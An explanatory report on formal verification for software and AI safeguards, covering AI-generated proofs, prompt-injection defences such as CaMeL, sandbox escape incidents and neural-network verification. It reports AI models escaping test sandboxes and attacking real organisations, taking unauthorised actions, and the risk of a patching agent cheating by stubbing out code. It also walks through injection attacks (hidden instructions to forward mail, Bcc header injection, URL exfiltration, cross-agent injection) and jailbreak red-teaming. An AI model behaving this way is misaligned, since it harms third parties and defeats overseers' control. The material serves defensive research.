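Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

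1. A compiler builds the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour, so the stray zero that the faulty `store` writes could not go unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove.
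3. A Claude agent writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug instead, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

The statement has this form:

> For every input shorter than 64 MB, every memory layout and every response of the modelled operating system, the program exits normally.

A fuzzer runs the same harness on one input at a time, whereas the theorem covers every input below the limit. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. To raise the limit, the researchers have to regenerate the statement and repeat the proof.

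Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that compression loses no data for inputs up to the limit.

An agent that can patch the code could also cheat, because the easiest way to prove that `store` never crashes is to replace it with a function that does nothing. The project therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for an audit.

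### Bugs the fuzzers had missed

The agent found hundreds of bugs in these libraries, although fuzzers had already been running the same harnesses. OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, and Lim and colleagues think a fuzzer is unlikely to try inputs that large.

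A larger version of `store` shows why. Suppose its buffer held 40 million bytes instead of 24, with the same off-by-one check. A fuzzer that picked lengths at random up to 64 million would need about 64 million attempts to hit the bad length, which would take about a week at a hundred attempts a second. It could take longer in practice, because fuzzers favour short inputs, which run faster. The proof would need the same two cases as before, and it would fail at the bad length just as quickly.

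Anthropic's project also included two proofs with stronger specifications, according to OpenNET. The first shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. For the second, the model wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved that it follows Python's semantics. This proof assumes that the written definition of those semantics is correct. To check that assumption, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

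### One modelled machine

Each theorem is about a single-threaded program running on a modelled RISC-V processor, with all its library code built into one file. Anthropic acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Most people also load the libraries when a program starts and use a different version of the standard C library. The agent's bug fixes in the source apply to every processor, but the guarantee that no other bugs remain applies only to the modelled machine.

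Leip describes a first step towards x86. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work in mid-September 2026, and six weeks later they published a machine-checked proof about complete runs of an x86 program on Linux. The x86 code is considerably more complicated than the RISC-V code. For example, the standard string-comparison function takes 14 instructions in the simple RISC-V version and 316 in the optimised x86 version that Zellic had to verify. Their theorem assumes the exact processor of their test machine and a single-threaded program, and it allows the program to crash during startup.

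People don't have to read the proofs, but they still have to check the harness, the theorem statement and the models of the processor and operating system, and to trust Rocq and the computer it runs on. At the time of Lim and colleagues' paper, outsiders could inspect the proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries.

"Never crashes" is also a much weaker property than functional correctness. A login function that accepted every password would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs like this, which break the implicit rules for how software should work. Fuzzers usually miss them, as no-crash proofs do, because nothing visibly fails. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Attackers can probably use similar methods to look for bugs these theorems don't exclude.

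### Proofs about one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification because it usually calls a library in only one way. They give an example of a library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces and close it. This is the reading function, slightly shortened:

```c
int h_read(handle_t *h, uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
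    if (h->pos >= h->cap) return 0;
    if (len > h->cap) len = h->cap;
    memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
    h->pos += len;
    return (int)len;
}
```

Here `cap` is the length of the data and `pos` is the position the reader has reached. The third line limits `len` to the total length of the data, when it should limit it to the number of bytes left. If the data has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, 24 are left. A second request for 40 bytes still passes the check and copies those 24 plus 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data, and those 16 could contain anything.

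The library's fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The position is always 0 on the first read, so the faulty check does no damage, and one could correctly prove that the harness never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. But any program that reads twice could trigger the bug.

Calling the functions in random order would not solve the problem. A program that reads from a closed stream may crash, but that is a bug in the calling program. The theorem must specify exactly what a well-behaved caller may do. The fuzz harness in effect covers only callers that read once, which is far too narrow.

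Lim and colleagues therefore propose a "verification harness" that treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and a value to use with it. The harness skips any operation that would break the library's rules, such as a read before the first open, so the possible inputs cover every legal order of calls and no illegal ones. One of these inputs makes the harness read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, so the theorem is false for the faulty library and trying to prove it would expose the bug.

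AI agents wrote these harnesses after extracting the rules from each library's code and documentation. The researchers then reviewed them by hand and didn't have to rewrite any. They covered 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs and compared how many of each library's functions the two kinds of harness use:

| Library | Fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
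| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These percentages measure how many functions a fuzz harness uses and ignore the order of calls, so they can overstate how thorough the harness is. The harness in the example uses all three functions and still misses the bug. The study excludes OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for that many would be too large to review properly. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, so the method would be most valuable for this kind of library, but that is also where it is least ready.

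Nobody had proved the new theorems when the paper came out. The researchers published the harnesses as a challenge and expect the proofs to be harder. A fuzz harness starts with a fresh library and follows one fixed sequence of calls, whereas a verification harness allows arbitrarily long sequences and a library that keeps state from earlier calls. The prover therefore has to find invariants, such as "`pos` never exceeds `cap`", and show that every function preserves them. Finding and proving invariants was also most of the work in seL4's first refinement. The harnesses also work as fuzz tests and have already exposed new bugs.

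### What a line of proof costs

At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, the 180 million lines of new proofs would have taken 18,000 person-years. If a person-year costs $200,000, that rate works out to about $20 a line, or $3.6 billion in total. Claude must have produced the proofs for a tiny fraction of that, but Lim and colleagues still list the cost of running the model among the things that have to improve before verification becomes routine.

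| | seL4 in 2009 | Anthropic and Theorem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Functional correctness | No crashes in 239 fuzz tests |
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | Programs of about 18,000 machine instructions each |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 600,000 lines per program |
| Ratio | 27 lines per line of C | 33 lines per machine instruction |
| Source of the specification | Written by experts | Generated from existing tests |

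However, cost per line exaggerates the gain. One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so Claude's proofs are probably several times longer than seL4's for the same amount of code, and they prove much less about it. CompCert's proofs are even shorter than seL4's, at eight lines per line of compiler code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Nobody needs to read Claude's proofs, so there is less reason to keep them short than there is for proofs that people have to maintain.

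The 2026 project also avoided two of the most expensive parts of the seL4 work. It took its specifications from existing tests, and it needed fewer invariants because each test starts from a fresh state. A fairer comparison would use the cost of an AI-written functional correctness proof for a kernel of similar size, including the work of deciding what the kernel should do.

The effort of maintaining a proof may matter more than the effort of writing the first one. Even a small change to seL4 could require a person-year of proof repairs. If an agent can prove the new version, as Claude did whenever it patched a library, developers would have less reason to avoid changing verified software.

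### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Galois, the company that designed Ivory for HACMS, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that finding bugs faster won't be enough, and that AI now makes it possible to prove critical software correct before attackers reach it. Galois sells this kind of work, but simple arithmetic supports its argument.

Suppose a large program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and its developers find and fix 95% of them. An attacker then has only a 5% chance of finding each of the remaining 50. The chance of finding at least one is still high:

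> 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the program started with only 20 flaws, the same developers would leave one, and the attacker's chance would be 5%. Searching and patching can therefore protect a small program fairly well, but they leave a large one exposed even when the developers are much better at searching than the attacker. A proof removes every flaw of the kind it covers, however many there were.

A proof also continues to hold when attackers get a better model, and developers have to redo it only if they change the code or discover that one of its assumptions is false. Those who rely on searching for flaws have to repeat the search with each new model, which may find flaws the last one missed. Kleppmann expects AI to increase the demand for proofs as well, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

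Attackers arguably have the advantage because they can ignore whatever is verified. They need only one usable flaw anywhere in a system, and most systems consist almost entirely of unverified code. Galois itself reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water infrastructure of the Monterrey area, which serves more than five million people. Patches also take time to reach users. OpenAI reports that Linux's maintainers are fixing the flaws quickly, but many devices rarely get updates.

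Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much when nobody has worked out what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They work for a verification company, so they have no obvious reason to play down what proofs can do.

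In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the pseudonymous author astrangeattractor suggests that funders who want a lower-risk bet start with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and plan from the outset how users will adopt the verified versions. The author also suggests funding other protections that work on larger programs and are ready sooner.

Judging by the results so far, defenders seem to gain most where code is small, widely used and easy to specify, because one proof can then protect many users against attackers of any strength. Attackers seem to gain more in large systems that change often, which will probably stay mostly unverified for years. A verified kernel can still limit the damage in such systems, as seL4 did on the helicopter.

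## AI safeguards built from isolation and permissions

Many AI safeguards are ordinary programs. A sandbox isolates the code that a model runs, and a permission check limits which tools an AI agent may use. Access controls protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Operators also log what agents do and need a way to shut the agents down.

The HACMS team left the camera's Linux system unverified and limited what an attacker inside it could reach. Developers can take much the same approach with a large language model. No one has proved that a model will ignore a malicious instruction, but developers can limit what the model can reach and prove properties of the small programs around it.

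| Safeguard | Property to prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Code inside can reach only the listed network addresses | The code does harm through a listed address |
| Tool permissions | A tool call runs only if the policy allows it | The policy allows a harmful call |
| Access to weights | Only listed programs can read the weights | A listed program leaks them |
| Logging | Every tool call enters the log before it runs, and the agent can't edit the log | Nobody reads the log in time |
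| Shutdown | After a stop command, none of the agent's programs on the machine run again | The agent has already started a program on another machine |

Two talks the seL4 Foundation lists for its 2026 summit describe components useful for confining AI agents, though none of the listed talks describes an agent confined by seL4. One covers Carrels, a prototype from the University of New South Wales that creates and deletes isolated containers while the system runs, an ability that sandboxes for agents would need. The other covers a project that lets someone work with an internet-connected system from a sensitive one, where only one small program has access to both.

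### An agent that reads web pages and sends email

Suppose an office agent can read web pages and send email. Its user asks it to find a supplier's opening hours and email them to a colleague, Dana. An attacker has added a line to the supplier's page that instructs any AI reading it to forward the user's recent messages to Eve. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content a model processes while working for someone else. The model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and may follow instructions in either.

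A safer design puts a small gate on each side of the model:

```
web   <->  page  <->  language  <->  email  <->  mail
pages      gate       model          gate        server
```

The language model takes the place of the helicopter's camera machine, so the designers assume that an attacker controls everything it does. The email gate takes the place of the cryptographic component. It holds the password to the mail account, which the model can't read, just as Linux couldn't read the aircraft's keys. The gate can be very short:

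```python
def send(recipient, subject, body):
    if recipient not in allowed:
        return "refused"
    mail_server.send(recipient, subject, body)
```

The user sets the list `allowed` before the agent reads anything, and the model can't change it. For this task it contains only Dana's address. The gate then has a property that one can prove:

> For every sequence of requests from the model, every message that leaves goes to a recipient in `allowed`.

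Only one line sends mail, and the function reaches it only after the check has passed. This argument doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so it holds for any injected text and for a model of any ability. It requires that the model have no other route to the mail server, which is the kind of isolation that seL4's integrity theorem covers.

Even this small gate could fail in ways the short argument overlooks. An email's header is made up of lines of text, so if the mail software copies the subject unchanged, a subject containing a line break followed by "Bcc:" and Eve's address would send her a hidden copy. The recipient the gate checked would still be Dana. (Verdi's unverified network code had a similar problem with line breaks.) The proof therefore has to be about the message as the mail server interprets it.

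Requesting a web page can also send information. If the model requests a page on Eve's website and puts the text of a private message in the web address, her server receives that text. The email gate therefore protects very little unless the page gate has its own list of permitted addresses.

No similar proof can show that an allowed message is harmless. The injected text might make the model tell Dana that the supplier has a new bank account. Dana is on the list, so the gate sends the message and the theorem still holds. Whether the message is harmful depends on who owns the account and what Dana does next, and neither is part of the program.

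The developers could narrow the channel, for example by letting the agent send Dana only an opening and a closing time for each day of the week. This would block the false bank details but not false opening hours. The agent also could not send Dana any other kind of message.

### Writing the plan before reading the page

A hand-written list for every task would be impractical. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more general solution in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two language models:

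1. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted content. It writes a plan as a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this information against a security policy.

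For the opening hours, the plan might be:

```python
page = read_page("supplier.example/hours")
hours = quarantined_model("Find the opening hours", page)
send_email("dana@firm.example", hours)
```

The injected line can change `hours`, but it can't add a step that emails Eve, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the page.

If the user had asked the agent to write to the contact person named on the page, the attacker could have replaced that person's address with Eve's without altering the plan. CaMeL therefore also tracks where values come from, so a policy can block messages to any address that came from an untrusted page. CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels on data that record its origin and permitted readers, unlike capabilities in seL4, which give their holders access to objects.

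Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in terms of control-flow integrity, an older idea from software security. In slightly simplified form:

The agent makes only tool calls that lie on a path through the plan and that the policy allows, regardless of the untrusted content.

Untrusted content can still determine which of the plan's existing paths is followed. If the plan is to email Dana when the supplier opens on Sundays and Raj when it doesn't, whoever controls the page listing the supplier's hours decides who gets the email.

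The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and planted attacks. Published summaries differ on the share of tasks CaMeL's developers reported it could complete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, while *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) gives 77%. The figures probably come from different versions of the CaMeL paper.

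*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL's released code with no attacks present. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 86.6% of the tasks without CaMeL and 64.9% with it. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 77.3% and 73.2%.

CaMeL's guarantee rests on an argument about its design, and nobody has proved that its interpreter implements that design correctly. Tallam and Miller suggest proving this in a proof assistant and cite CompCert as evidence that it is feasible. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found a flaw in the interpreter, and such a proof would probably have exposed it. Suppose a plan sets the recipient to Dana but changes it to Raj if a web page says the supplier is closed. If the page says the supplier is open, the recipient remains Dana and can keep its trusted label, even though the page determined the outcome.

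Tallam and Miller also describe leaks through effects that the labels don't track. If a plan fetches a page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. Such leaks resemble the timing leaks that seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover.

### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so a plan can fail after most of its work is done. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the plan before any tool runs. Their system turns the plan into a model with finitely many states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through it. One of their rules for direct messages is:

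> AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids any plan that could send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If a plan breaks the rule, the model checker returns the path that violates it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. The method can also enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and rules that something must eventually happen, such as closing a ticket.

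The static check covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment. In a run without attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked the plans for 17 of the 97 tasks, even though every task was a legitimate user request. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the plans didn't accomplish them, which a stronger model might have avoided.

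### When one agent instructs another

A system can be insecure even when each component satisfies the theorem proved about it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

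The database agent and the coordinator handled the hidden instruction as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary containing the instruction into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as if it came from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the instruction and added the outside email to its plan.

The fix is to give each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model has no access to the data. This keeps untrusted text out of every plan, provided the interpreter tracks all dependencies correctly.

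The researchers tested the repair on five models, with 949 attacks on each. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded. Protecting each agent separately reduced this to 0.2%, and the repaired version stopped every attack. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit for that model. For the other models, the result is good evidence that the repair stops these attacks, but the case that it would stop new ones depends on the argument about its design.

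On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, individual CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these drops were only 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its plan, so it can't add one when a tool returns something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

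### Permissions that no task needed

An attack benchmark can make a loose defence look safe if the model ignores the attacks. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the defences directly. For each AgentDojo task, they generated tool calls that the task needed and others it didn't, then recorded which ones each defence allowed.

In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct call changes the amount of payment 7 to 1,200. An attack planted in the notice redirects payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a defence that checks only the tool's name must allow both or block both.

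The results are summarised as leakage, the weighted share of unneeded calls that a defence allows. A harmless read counts once, and an irreversible action that affects money or other people counts 27 times. The last row of the table shows a simple rule, included for comparison, that allows every tool the task needs, with any arguments. In the other rows, Claude Sonnet 5 either wrote the policies or plans, or judged the calls.

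| Defence | Leakage | Planted attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, a model that judges each call | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent, a policy that changes as results arrive | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A, a policy written once per task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
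| Auto mode in Claude Code, a model that judges each call | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| Tool names only | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |

The first four defences leak at rates too similar to rank reliably, and about three quarters of the labels for needed and unneeded calls come from the researchers' own rules, not the benchmark's. The defences differ much more in how many tasks agents completed. Progent and AC4A leak about equally, but agents finished 37 percentage points more of the tasks with Progent than with AC4A. Progent also leaked only 3.4% when the researchers counted each call at every stage of a task, because its policy becomes stricter as the agent works.

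In the rent task, CaMeL blocked even the correct payment, presumably because the new amount came from the landlord's notice, which it treats as untrusted. Progent allowed the correct payment but would also have allowed a rent of 0.01.

In CaMeL, Progent and AC4A, a language model writes the plan or policy that ordinary software then enforces. Even with a proof that the software enforces it exactly, the model might have allowed too much. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with identical inputs, the five defences gave the same answer only 91% to 98% of the time.

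### Test machines with an open connection

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were online, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Irregular, the outside evaluator involved in all four, confirmed that it had accidentally made internet access available. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta confirmed a similar error by its own evaluator.

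Verifying the configuration could have prevented these incidents under certain conditions. A cybersecurity test would need a proof that the test machines have no path to any address outside the exercise, much as HACMS had a proof about initial capabilities. An attempt to prove this would have failed because such a path existed. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

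However, the proof needs a specification that both companies accept. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. If Irregular's description of the test had allowed internet access, the configuration would have matched it and the proof would have succeeded, so somebody at Anthropic would still have had to read the description and object.

A much simpler check might also have been enough, such as trying to open a public website from inside each test machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration alone. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A proof would be most useful where a network has too many indirect routes to try one by one.

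Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In one, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so checking the configuration would not have been enough. A verified kernel might have helped, but only if the flaw was in software that the kernel replaced or confined. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. A proof would only have confirmed that the connection was as intended.

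Irregular considers internet access necessary for fully testing a model's cyber abilities, according to *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026). In such tests, the safeguard has to allow some actions on the internet and forbid others, which is far harder to specify than blocking the connection entirely.

The incidents also show that logging is of little use unless someone reviews the logs. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review. The incident was already on record, but the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

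### Persuaded users and broad permissions

A gate restricts the agent but not the people who read its messages. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL may stop the agent from forwarding the file, but if the agent's summary repeats the instruction, a reader might send it. An attacker could also persuade the user to paste a harmful instruction into the original request, which CaMeL treats as fully trusted.

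Asking the user to approve doubtful actions has a similar weakness, because people who see many warnings start approving actions without reading them. Tallam and Miller would let agents read low-risk data freely, but would require a quick confirmation before agents change the user's own files and strong authentication for irreversible or external actions such as payments. This would mean fewer warnings, but a user the attacker has already convinced would still approve the payment.

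The most useful agents are also the hardest to restrict. A coding agent typically has a shell, a tool that accepts almost any command its user could type. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents with a shell and found that neither measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which were much simpler than the full CaMeL system. One likely difficulty is that a gate in front of a shell has to work out from a command's text what the command will do, while the email gate only has to compare an address with a list. Developers could replace the shell with a few narrow tools, much as Boeing's engineers gave the camera a few narrow channels, but the agent could then do only the jobs its developers had foreseen.

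## AI safeguards that are themselves learned models

A gate can compare an email address with a list, but it can't determine whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody make a weapon. Developers use learned safeguards for that. They train the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or they train a second model, called a classifier, to block requests and answers that it scores as dangerous.

A correctness proof for such a classifier would need a theorem like this:

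> For every text *t*, the classifier blocks *t* if and only if *t* is harmful.

Nobody can prove that a classifier blocks every harmful text without a definition of "harmful" as precise as seL4's definition of what happens when one thread sends another a message. Current definitions are written in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), for example, describes Anthropic's rules for chemical weapons, which permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. People can apply such rules to most texts but will disagree about some, and a text's harm also depends on who reads it and what they already know. Defining "harmful" as whatever the classifier blocks would make the claim true of every classifier.

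The inside of the model has no specification either. The seL4 team could verify its kernel function by function because programmers had written each function for a purpose. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody decides what any one of them should do. The arithmetic is completely known, so the model has the equivalent of seL4's C code, but it lacks the abstract specification that the code is supposed to refine.

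### A property that can be stated

Researchers who verify neural networks therefore mostly prove a more modest property, local robustness. For a network, an input *x* and a distance ε, it reads:

> For every input *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most ε in each coordinate, the network puts *x*′ in the same class as *x*.

In an image, the coordinates are the brightness values of the pixels. An ε of 1/255 lets an attacker make each value one step lighter or darker on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The property can be stated without defining a cat or a stop sign, and it rules out a well-known attack in which changes too small to notice make a classifier fail. Testing can't establish the property because there are too many variants to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with three choices for each, the number of variants has 1,466 digits.

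Verifiers instead calculate limits on what the network can output. Here is a network with one input, two neurons and a score `s`, where a positive score means "harmless":

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
s = 1.5 - a - b
```

Suppose the input is 0 and ε is 1, so `x` can be anything from −1 to 1. The simplest method works out a range for each neuron in turn. Both `a` and `b` lie between 0 and 1, so `s` is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound doesn't prove that the score stays positive, because the separate ranges don't capture that `a` and `b` can't both be large.

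A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line. For `x` between −1 and 1, `a` is at most (1 + `x`)/2 and `b` is at most (1 − `x`)/2. The two bounds always add up to 1, so `s` is at least 0.5 and the network is robust.

If the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as `x` ≥ 0 and `x` ≤ 0, and bounds each separately. Each neuron it splits on can double the number of cases, so splitting on 50 neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. A method that is fast for all networks is unlikely to exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that encodes logic formulas as networks, so a verifier must solve a famously hard search problem to get the right answer.

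### What verifiers can handle

The competition attracted 13 tools in 2026. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The networks included these:

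| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network's parameter count can overstate how hard it is to verify. The image generators are large but have only five inputs that can vary, and some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change. VGG-16 is still the largest network in the competition, and its benchmark dates from 2022.

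Language models are also transformers, but the competition's vision transformers are tiny because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. One version of Gemma 3, an open language model of moderate size, has 27 billion parameters, more than 350,000 times as many as those vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models, but the competition included no such model.

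Making networks robust also reduces their accuracy. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, but without this guarantee. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 tasks across six networks.

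The verifiers make mistakes. The competition's organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one new tool, 94 from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that an independent program can check, as proof assistants already do.

### From robust sentences to safe answers

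The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest thing in the competition to an AI safeguard. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The benchmark's designers paraphrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifiers then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

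Such a proof covers the small network but not the language model in front of it. If an attacker finds a wording that the language model maps to a point outside the box, the theorem doesn't apply, even if a person would see it as an obvious paraphrase. A small numerical change to an image usually doesn't change its meaning, but in text, "delete all the files" and "delete none of the files" differ by only a couple of words, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common.

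A proof of local robustness also covers only the neighbourhood of a known input. If a classifier wrongly passes a dangerous request, it can pass every nearby request just as robustly. Proving the property for a million known requests would cover a million small neighbourhoods, and an attacker can write a request outside all of them.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing description of a model's internals by working out what algorithm the network has learned. A correct explanation should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

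Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but there are already about 17 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a proof can show that larger numbers get more attention and that the copying works, without going through every list.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but for a given length, proofs based on more faithful explanations of the model guaranteed more. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looks like noise. It hardly affects a typical run, but a short proof has to use a worst-case bound for each piece of it, and those bounds add up.

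In a follow-up, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier work, which had seemed reasonable, gave no useful guarantee. The method is therefore a strict test of whether researchers understand a model. But both tasks have a known right answer for every input, unlike the task of classifying harmful text.

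### Thousands of hours against a learned safeguard

When no theorem covers a learned safeguard, the evidence for it comes from attempts to break it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have been through some of the largest organised tests of this kind. The classifiers block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules. The testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field.

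Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for success. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten questions. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased computation by 23.7%.

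One participant appeared to have succeeded because of an ordinary programming error. The server could keep sending up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Developers could prove that no token reaches the user after a flag, because that is a precise property of a small program, even though they can't prove the classifier correct.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four successive designs with eight questions. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail.

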